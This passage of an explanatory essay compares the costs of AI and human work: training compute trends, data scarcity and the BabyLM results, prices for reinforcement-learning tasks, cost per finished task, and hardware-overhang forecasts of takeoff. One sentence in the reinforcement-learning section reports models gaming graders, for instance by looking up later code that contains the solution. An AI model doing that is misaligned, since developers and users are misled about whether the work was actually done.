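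The timing of the payments is a more serious difference. A family pays for a child gradually, but an AI company must commit to chips and data centres years before it knows how many customers it will have, and copying an AI lowers the cost per worker only if there is demand for the copies. Since the end of 2025, Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure under agreements that last up to 20 years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that overestimating the growth in demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

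### How fast the cost of a given ability falls

Educating an engineer takes about as long as it did a generation ago, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling quickly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

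At that rate, the computation needed to match Grok 4 would fall from 500 lifetimes' worth to one after nine halvings, or six years. The price would fall faster because chips are also getting cheaper. With computation per dollar rising 27% a year, the $490 million final run would cost about $136 million after one year and $11 million after three. Split among 21 copies, the $11 million would match the cost of raising one person per copy, ignoring lifespan.

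The trend may not be so smooth. Predicting text is not the same as doing useful work, and the data stop in 2023, before companies began to put much of their effort into training models to reason step by step. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to trace the sources of the gains. In small models, the improvements they could identify added up to less than a hundredfold over the same period, far less than the trend implies. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computation. Progress that depends on a few such changes could stall for years or jump suddenly, and developers with little computing power would benefit less from it.

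Leading companies have spent more on training despite the savings. Epoch AI estimated the hardware and energy costs of 45 frontier models and found that the cost of a final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train frontier models has also been doubling annually, although the hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

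*Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If physical computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about 14-fold. Forecasters used to expect much less. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in 2025 John Crox checked Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts against data from 2020 to 2025 and found that both had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. In those years developers did a good deal both to remove the extra cost of artificial minds and to pay it, whereas premise 4 of the cost argument holds that nobody will do either quickly.

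## How much data machines and people need

More computation helps a model learn only if the model has enough data. Developers train today's models on far more words than any child hears, and the supply of text is finite. If developers run out of useful data before their models reach human ability, spending more on chips might not help.

### Words heard and words read

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate by Gilkerson and colleagues that children come across about 2 million to 7 million words a year. That adds up to between 28 million and 98 million words by age 14. A keen reader might double the lower figure.

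Companies often keep the size of their training sets secret, but it is possible to work out a figure for Llama 3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. A common rule is to train a model on 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, each about 0.8 of an English word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, report that Meta used about ten times as much text as the rule calls for. With 70 billion parameters, that gives

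70 billion × 20 × 10 = 14 trillion tokens ≈ 11 trillion words.

That is between 110,000 and 400,000 times as many words as a 14-year-old has come across. At 7 million words a year, a person would need 1.6 million years to hear them all.

Some of the gap reflects breadth. A large model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and many languages, and no teenager has learned all of those. But a teenager can also learn some tasks from a few examples when a model needs thousands, so breadth is unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000.

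### What children see and touch

A common reply is that words are a tiny part of what children take in. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day has spent about 260 million seconds awake by the age of 14. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bits a second, both eyes together have sent the brain about 640 terabytes by that age, or about 11 times as much as Llama 3's training text at four bytes a token.

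A different way of counting gives the opposite answer. Villalobos and colleagues treat one second of video as about 30 tokens, which makes 14 years of sight 7.7 billion tokens. Llama 3's training text was 1,800 times larger. The two answers differ by a factor of 20,000 because most of what the eye receives each second repeats what it received the second before, and nobody knows how much of the rest helps a child learn.

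Children who are blind from birth are a better test, because they get none of this visual data and still learn to speak. Some start a little later than sighted children, but they generally acquire ordinary grammar and even use words like "look" and "see" sensibly. So a huge stream of images can't be necessary for learning a language from so few words.

However, blind children still handle objects, move around and hear tones of voice, and the people around them answer when they speak. Their success doesn't show that a transcript of everything they heard would be enough. It is also weak evidence about skills other than language, such as repairing a pump, where sight may matter much more to the learner.

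### Models on a child's ration of words

Researchers have tested how well a machine can learn from about as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly contest to train the best language model on a small body of text. Entrants in the "Strict" track may use fewer than 100 million words, and those in "Strict-Small" fewer than 10 million, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The organisers of the first contest supplied a mixture of speech to children, transcribed conversation, children's books and other text such as Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of this mixture was language that children would plausibly encounter. The organisers tested every model on 39 tasks covering grammar, language understanding and how the models generalise.

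*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the 2023 contest did better in the organisers' evaluation than Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Most of a large model's training text therefore seems unnecessary for the abilities these tests measure.

The second contest added a track in which models could learn from images as well as words, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. That may only mean that current methods make poor use of images. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also found that entries trained with more computation tended to do much better on the same amount of text. Developers can therefore make up for some missing text by using more computation. The 2026 contest keeps the same word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*,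 2026).

With so little text, a model's performance depends heavily on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a BabyLM model's bias comes from its architecture, training method and starting values, and may be nothing like a human's. This is a problem for researchers who want to use the models to explain how children learn, but it is encouraging for engineers because it means a better design can replace data.

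The BabyLM tests don't show that 100 million words would be enough to train an AI engineer. A model can learn to judge whether a sentence is grammatical without learning any chemistry or how to tell why an experiment failed. Even if a model can learn a language from less text, developers may still need trillions of words to give it knowledge and general skill.

### A claimed proof that learning from data can't work

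van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no realistic amount of data or computation would be enough. They claim to prove that creating human-like cognition by learning from examples is *intractable*, which means that the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem. A method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1e30.

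Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They limit only the size of the program Ingenia produces, and they assume that a suitable program exists.

They also set a very low standard for success. The program has to choose a human-like behaviour only slightly more often than random guessing would, and the method has to find such a program only some of the time. The margin over guessing must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

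Their proof connects the task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit answer, and is told that either some short, fast program predicts the answer every time or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

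The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give the method examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run it many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

This would solve the puzzle quickly and almost always correctly. Since the puzzle is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning must be too. They infer that systems built in the next few decades are "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity such as language. They call current models "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. Building the capacities separately wouldn't help, they argue, because a fast way to build and combine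 the parts would be a fast way to build the whole.

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method that learns human behaviour need not work on the puzzle's examples, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

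Guerzhoy supports this by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics is the same if photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, so the proof would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable. But neural networks have learned to do this successfully since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

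Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the training data include what people write down, but without it the task can become unreasonable, like predicting a coded message without the secret key.

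Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is achievable. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. Anyone who thinks no physical process could tractably do this has to accept either that a very widely held assumption in computer science is wrong or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good answer to the claim that making minds is intractable by any method, but a weaker one to the claim about learning from examples, since evolution had no human speakers to imitate.

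Children are a more direct counterexample, since they learn to behave like the people around them from fewer than 100 million words. They presumably can because they start with the right inductive biases, and the theorem gives no reason to think that engineers can't find biases that work too. Guerzhoy's objection therefore seems to rule out using the theorem in the cost argument. Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, while premise 3 requires a limit on AI that can do research, whether or not it behaves like a person.

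### When the text runs out

The practical problem is the limited supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that the stock of public human-written text good enough for training was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is about 21 times what Meta used for Llama 3-70B. The researchers gave an 80% chance that developers would come to use all of the stock between 2026 and 2032.

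The date when developers run out of text depends on how they balance training costs against running costs. If they train the best model they can with a given amount of computation, the stock of text is enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP, 100 times the computation that xAI used for Grok 4. Villalobos and colleagues expected a run of that size in 2028. But companies often train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. With five times the recommended text, they would use up the stock by 2027, and with 100 times, by 2025.

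The study's 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The revised estimate is higher because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that a model could be trained on the same text several times without much loss. This revision is a reason to treat the later dates as rough too.

Developers can also keep enlarging their models after the supply of text stops growing. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more computation before progress levels off. After that, they say, developers would need new methods, such as training on AI-written text, learning from other kinds of data, or learning more from each word. They expect some of these to succeed because companies will invest more in them as text becomes scarce. This forecast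 is plausible, but it depends on research that nobody had yet done. At the time, AI-written data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding.

Companies can't solve the problem by paying people to write more ordinary text, because another 11 trillion words would cost $1.1 trillion at ten cents a word. The text they buy has to teach a model far more per word than a typical web page does.

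### Examples and practice for sale

Companies now buy tasks for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error. Each task needs an instruction, an environment to work in (such as a copy of a spreadsheet program), and a grader that scores the result. The model tries the same task many times, and training makes it more likely to use the methods that scored well. Developers also train the model to imitate successful attempts, which requires only one good attempt per task.

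In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain report what 18 people in this business told them about prices. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, however. A company that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. They cite one estimate that the computation to train a model on a task costs about $2,400, which is more than the task itself usually costs.

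Estimates of total spending vary widely. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. The venture capital firm Wing estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The higher figure is best treated as an upper estimate because it comes from budget discussions rather than actual spending.

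Even $1 billion a year would be small compared with the cost of computing. Six months of that spending, $500 million, would be at most about 8% of what Anthropic spent on computing for development in the first half of 2026. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was about $19 billion. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

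This kind of training can produce large gains without new web text. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from what it did after the initial training. Other companies, especially Google, still gained a lot from larger initial training runs.

A larger budget doesn't guarantee good tasks. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, such as looking up a later version of the code that contains the solution, and it takes many rounds of testing to make a grader reliable. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model has nothing to learn from if its attempts all fail or all succeed. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including making sure they weren't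 getting an AI to do it. More money can pay for more checking, but it takes time to build an organisation that does it well.

### Skills that take years to learn

Computers can provide huge amounts of practice when they can run the whole exercise. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by imitating recorded human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Human professionals reach a similar level in their twenties or earlier. AlphaStar's need for so much more practice hardly mattered, because DeepMind could run many games at once, faster than people play them.

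A laboratory experiment can't be sped up in the same way. Suppose a model has to learn 1,000 laboratory tasks and needs 64 attempts at each. (Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model could solve at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.) If each attempt takes two weeks and costs $5,000, the 64,000 attempts cost $320 million. Done one after another, they would take about 2,500 years, but 1,000 laboratory benches could finish them in about two and a half years. A human trainee might need only 50 attempts in total, which would cost $250,000, because people carry over much more from one task to the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that developers will find a way for AGI to learn such skills faster than humans do.

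The $320 million development cost is spread across all the model's copies, so training the model becomes cheaper than training the same number of people once there are more than 1,280 copies. If 10,000 copies each handle 1,000 cases a year, the next version can also learn from all 10 million cases, provided customers agree to share them and somebody records how each one turned out.

For skills that a computer can test quickly, such as programming and much office work, companies can therefore mostly buy the data they need, and so far they have spent less on it than on chips. Text shortages may raise the price of data without stopping progress. Money helps less with skills whose results appear slowly. A company can pay to put 10,000 patients in a trial at once, but it has to wait five years to learn how many survive that long. Old records help only with treatments that doctors have already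 tried. Human researchers have to wait just as long, so this limit does little to keep AI from replacing them, but it could slow progress by either.

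## What AI work costs beside human work

A trained model costs money to run each time it does a job. An employer's cost for a working program or a correct translation includes the failed attempts.

### The cost of a finished task

The fair comparison with a person is the cost of one finished task at the same quality. Let a be the cost of an attempt, c the cost of checking the result, and p the share of attempts that succeed. If every attempt has the same chance, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a finished task costs

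(a + c) / p.

Suppose an *agent* (an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) can attempt a job for $2. A person paid $60 an hour would take two hours to do the same job, at a cost of $120. The agent succeeds one time in five, and someone on the same wage spends half an hour checking each attempt. A finished job then costs an average of ($2 + $30) / 0.2 = $160, a third more than having the person do it. If the agent were free, the checking alone would still cost $150 per finished job. At $2 an attempt, raising the success rate to 50% would lower the cost to $64.

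The employer could also let the agent try once and hand the job to the person if it fails. If H is the person's price, this costs an average of a + c + (1 − p)H, which is less than H whenever a + c is less than pH. Repeated attempts are cheaper than the person under the same condition. In the example, the agent has to succeed at least 27% of the time. The single attempt is often more realistic, because a model that fails at a task may well fail again for the same reason.

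The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. When the checker misses one, the resulting damage adds to the cost of the AI's work, just as mistakes by people add to the cost of human work.

Users can often pay for a higher success rate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five tasks at several levels of "thinking effort", which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. On one task, an agent given only the raw bug report succeeded in 47% of runs at low effort and 99% at high effort. High effort is therefore cheaper per success unless each attempt costs more than 2.1 times as much as at low effort, and any spending on checking the results favors high effort further. More structured descriptions of the same bug raised the success rate to 99.6%, so better instructions also reduced spending on failed attempts.

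The price of an attempt varies even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) ran data-analysis agents on several models and found that, at October 2026 list prices, a run cost 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model, and $8.46, about 150 times as much, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But if an analyst spends $30 worth of time checking each result, an attempt costs $30.06 with GLM and $38.46 with Astra. Astra is then cheaper per finished analysis if it succeeds 64% of the time and GLM 50%.

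### Agents and engineers on the same tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It has also charted how the time horizons of several models grow with the money spent on each attempt, with a curve for human software engineers. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used this chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* to calculate an "hourly" cost for each agent, by dividing the agent's cost for a task by the hours a person would need to do it.

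The human engineers cost $120 an hour. At its most economical task length, each agent cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Longer tasks cost far more per hour, because each further dollar of computation extends the time horizon by less. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks it could do, o3 cost $350 an hour.

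These prices are per attempt, and half the attempts fail on tasks as long as the model's time horizon. The table applies the formula to Ord's figures and adds the cost of an engineer who spends 15 minutes checking each attempt.

| Agent and task length | One attempt | Finished task, no checking | Finished task, with checking | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $10 | $20 | $80 | $90 |
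| GPT-5, 2 hours | $240 | $480 | $540 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $525 | $1,050 | $1,110 | $180 |

GPT-5 costs less than a quarter as much as the engineer on the 45-minute task, but if a person has to check its work, that uses up most of the saving. The saving remains if automatic tests can do the checking instead.

Ord warns against relying on the higher figures. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from that of an earlier one, o1, and he suspects the estimates are several times too high. If GPT-5 cost a quarter as much, the two-hour task would come to $180 with checking, and the agent would cost less than the engineer. The chart also covers only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier. He considers it moderate evidence that agents with longer time horizons cost more per hour, and that the gap is therefore growing between what METR's trend shows to be possible and what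 is worth paying for.

Longer tasks can also cost more because agents fail at them more often. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in its work, and completes half of all two-hour tasks. A ten-hour task is five such stretches in a row, so the agent completes it once in 32 attempts on average. A person's cost for the ten-hour task is only five times that of the two-hour one. An employer can avoid most of the agent's added cost by dividing the project into five parts and checking each before starting the next. The agent then needs an average of two attempts per part, or ten short attempts in all, and someone has to check each attempt. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better, so the calculation mainly applies to agents that don't.

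### Whether the high prices last

Ord has also argued that advanced models will remain expensive to run. In his view, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more tokens on every task to benefit from it. Unlike the cost of training, this cost per task doesn't shrink as a model gains customers. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times more computation when the model runs.

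Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities are often expensive to use, but objects that Ord's comparison can't show how cheap an ability becomes later, because it covers only agents that were among the best available when they came out. Developers reduce the cost by training smaller models to imitate larger ones and by teaching models to reason in fewer words. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

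Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that takes a $50,000 run today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI also gives little weight to the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the horizontal axis and training methods have probably improved since.

The two sides mostly describe different users, with Ord covering what people pay for the newest ability and Epoch AI what they pay if they can wait. At $350 an hour and a 50% success rate, o3 cost about six times as much as an engineer for the same finished work, not counting the cost of checking it. At Epoch AI's rates of price decline, that gap would close in 9 to 13 months. A year's delay gives little support to premise 4 of the cost argument, which requires a lasting extra cost.

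In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on the market between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. They attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

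The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs and is the benchmark most like paid work. Prices on it fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

Some studies of the price per token have reported much faster falls. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the price of a million tokens from a GPT-3.5-level model dropped from $20 to 7 cents in about two years. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But a newer model may use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price of an answer may fall more slowly than the price of a token.

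In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a study that also counts the tokens used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, o3 reached a score on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents. Costs fell fastest when a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year), and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models for such tests, that a good score is not the same as useful work, and that customers don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears.

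Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower fall. He used benchmark scores to place models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how the list price per token for a given capability changed across all the models on sale. It fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's price would have recorded a fall of only 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

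The estimates disagree partly because some follow the whole market and others follow only the cheapest model that is good enough, and perhaps also because they cover different levels of ability. Zhu found that the lowest price for a model above the median capability of January 2025 fell by 37% a year, or 1.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar 1.7-fold fall for the weakest group of models on GPQA Diamond, but a 31-fold fall for the strongest group. Prices seem to fall fastest for abilities that have recently become available.

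Zhu has withdrawn a result for the price per completed task that appeared in an earlier version of his paper. His source measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. The resulting estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so he says they can't test the 13-fold figure. His per-token result ignores discounts. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, and he found no further fall in the first seven months of 2026.

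The price of answering benchmark questions with AI has probably fallen several-fold each year, but it is much less certain that the price of finished work has. None of these studies includes the cost of the human time spent on checking, which doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper. In the $160 example, a tenfold cut in the price of an attempt would save only $9.

### Bills larger than the payroll

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that companies were spending more on AI than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice-president of applied deep learning, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them*, presented this as a sign that agents cost more than the people they replace.

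Catanzaro's team is a poor example for comparing the cost of AI work with that of human work. As Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* points out, the team helps make Nvidia's foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Its staff are well paid, with one vacancy for a senior engineer offering $192,000 to $243,000, but training and testing such models takes enormous amounts of computing. The staff use the chips as research equipment, much as astronomers use a telescope, so even if the computing costs more than their salaries, that doesn't show that hiring more people could have replaced it.

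Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget, largely on coding tools such as Claude Code. Jacobs explains in *At Nvidia, compute already costs more than employees* that companies pay for tokens by the request, so the cost rises with use and is harder to predict than that of a software licence. The reports don't give the size of the budget or how much work the engineers got done with it. They show that Uber's engineers used more AI than the company had planned for, which could just as well be because the tools were good value.

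A large AI bill per employee can raise or lower the cost per unit of work, depending on how much more the employee produces. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and finishes 100 projects, at $2,000 each. Her employer then spends $300,000 a year on AI tokens for her, and she finishes 400. The AI costs more than she does, but the cost per project has fallen to $1,250. If she had finished only 150 projects, the cost per project would have risen to $3,333.

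Bills can also grow because the price is falling. If a task becomes ten times cheaper and a company responds by giving its agents 20 times as many tasks, it spends twice as much. Tasks can also use more computing, since an agent sends a model many requests to do one job. According to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, the research firm Gartner expects that the computing cost of a process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models. But an agent that takes over a whole job can cost five times as much as one that drafts emails and still be cheaper than a person.

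Some of the money is probably wasted. Landymore reports that Meta judges employees partly on how much AI they use and that engineers elsewhere compete over their token bills, some of which exceed $150,000 a month. Rewarding token use encourages more of it, whether or not it is useful. Tom's Hardware cites a study in which more than 80% of companies that used AI saw no productivity gain.

These bills are far from typical. Anthropic recently raised its estimate of a developer's spending from $6 to $13 per active day. At $13 a day, 220 working days would come to about $2,900, or 1.5% of the lower salary in Nvidia's advertisement. Saving an engineer on that salary about 30 hours a year would cover the cost of the tokens.

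### Which work is cheaper now

AI is already cheaper than people at tasks where it usually succeeds and where checking takes little time. The clearest case is answering factual or scientific questions. Answering a GPQA question with GPT-5.6 Luna costs 0.04 cents, which a person paid $60 an hour earns in about a fortieth of a second. AI is probably also cheaper for routine translation, sorting and summarising documents, and short programming tasks that come with automatic tests. A data-analysis run on GPT-6 Astra costs as much as eight and a half minutes of a $60-an-hour analyst's time, so it is cheaper if the analyst would have needed an hour and can check the answer in a few minutes.

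In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that AI needed to become more than 100,000 times more cost-effective before AGI could compete with people, a figure that rests on their high estimate of the brain's computation. Agents now cost less than people on some tasks while using far less computation than that, so the cost of matching a brain was the wrong guide to the cost of at least those tasks.

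AI is usually not cheaper than human workers for whole projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance work, such as architecture, animation and web applications, to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. If a freelancer charges $600, an agent with that success rate saves money only if attempting the project and checking the result together cost less than $95. The agent would do better if the client knew in advance which projects suited it, since some kinds are presumably much easier for it than others.

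The problem persists with newer models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. While p is close to zero, cheaper computing does little to make models useful for such work, because they almost never finish the task.

People also keep an advantage where checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, or where a hidden mistake would be very expensive. A lawyer who has to read every case an agent cites, and look for any it missed, may save little by using it. But most jobs include both tasks that suit agents and tasks that suit people. An engineer can have an agent fix a bug that has a test, and still make the design decision that nobody can check until the product ships. The employer saves money on the bug fix without replacing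 the engineer.

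## How costs enter forecasts of takeoff

Anyone forecasting the speed of takeoff has to decide which of these costs matters, and when. That depends partly on which technology arrives last. If computing power arrives last, the first human-level systems will be expensive and will spread only as computing gets cheaper. If software arrives last, there may already be enough computers to run millions of copies of those systems.

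### What arrives last

Suppose the software for a human-level AI is ready, but running it takes a machine that costs $1 billion. The first copy appears when somebody can pay for the machine, and a second copy costs another $1 billion. If the software instead arrives 20 years later, and the price of computing halves every two years until then, $1 billion buys enough hardware to run about 1,000 copies on the first day. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term "hardware overhang" for this second case, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is ready.

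In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) thought that writing an intelligent program from scratch might be so hard that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to write one. Researchers could then copy a brain instead, creating a whole brain emulation, or "upload", much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how it works.

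Hanson expected a "sharp transition" once uploads could earn money. A copy of an upload needs no childhood or schooling, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build artificial brains and somebody would pay for them. A copy could borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Hanson also saw reasons for delay. New workers learn most of a job from colleagues, who would at first be humans working at human speed, so very fast hardware might not be worth its price.

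Carl Shulman discussed brain emulation and fast takeoff in a published debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, and later extended the reasoning to AI in general. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from the claim by Moravec and others that cheap hardware will soon lead to human-level software. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. New ideas may be rare, and experiments take time, so 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

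Shulman and Sandberg conclude that people who think hardware is the limit should expect an early takeoff that at first goes no faster than hardware improves, while people who think software is the limit should expect a late and very sudden one. They find it hard to make a coherent case for a takeoff that is both late and gradual.

That is awkward for the cost argument, whose supporters often expect AGI to arrive late and spread slowly. But both can be true if sufficiently powerful hardware arrives late. If a human-level system needs 1e20 FLOP/s and chips improve slowly, computing power could remain the last thing missing for decades. The cost argument therefore depends on a high estimate of the computation required and on the software being ready before the chips.

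In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) roughly estimated the odds that hardware, neuroscience or scanning would be the last requirement met for brain emulation. He simulated 100,000 histories with random values for the level of detail required, the project's budget ($1 million to $1 billion), the growth of computing power, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. Hardware came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

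When hardware was the last technology to arrive, $1 million bought at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When neuroscience or scanning came last, the same money often bought up to 1,000 emulations, and billions in the most extreme quarter of cases. The odds of each coming last are sensitive to the price data used. A different set of historical computer prices cut the chance for hardware to 32% and raised it for neuroscience to 51%. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning. Since a human wiring map would currently cost $8.6 trillion, scanning seems much more likely to come last than the model's estimate of 8%.

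*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that the amount of warning people get also depends on which technology needed for brain emulation arrives last. If hardware is last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals for years, and everyone will know how much more computing power a human needs. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure. But emulation may not matter much for takeoff, since AI is likely to reach human-level intelligence first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulation would be valuable mainly in the unlikely case that a global moratorium on AI gives it time to mature.

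### Whether trained AI has an overhang

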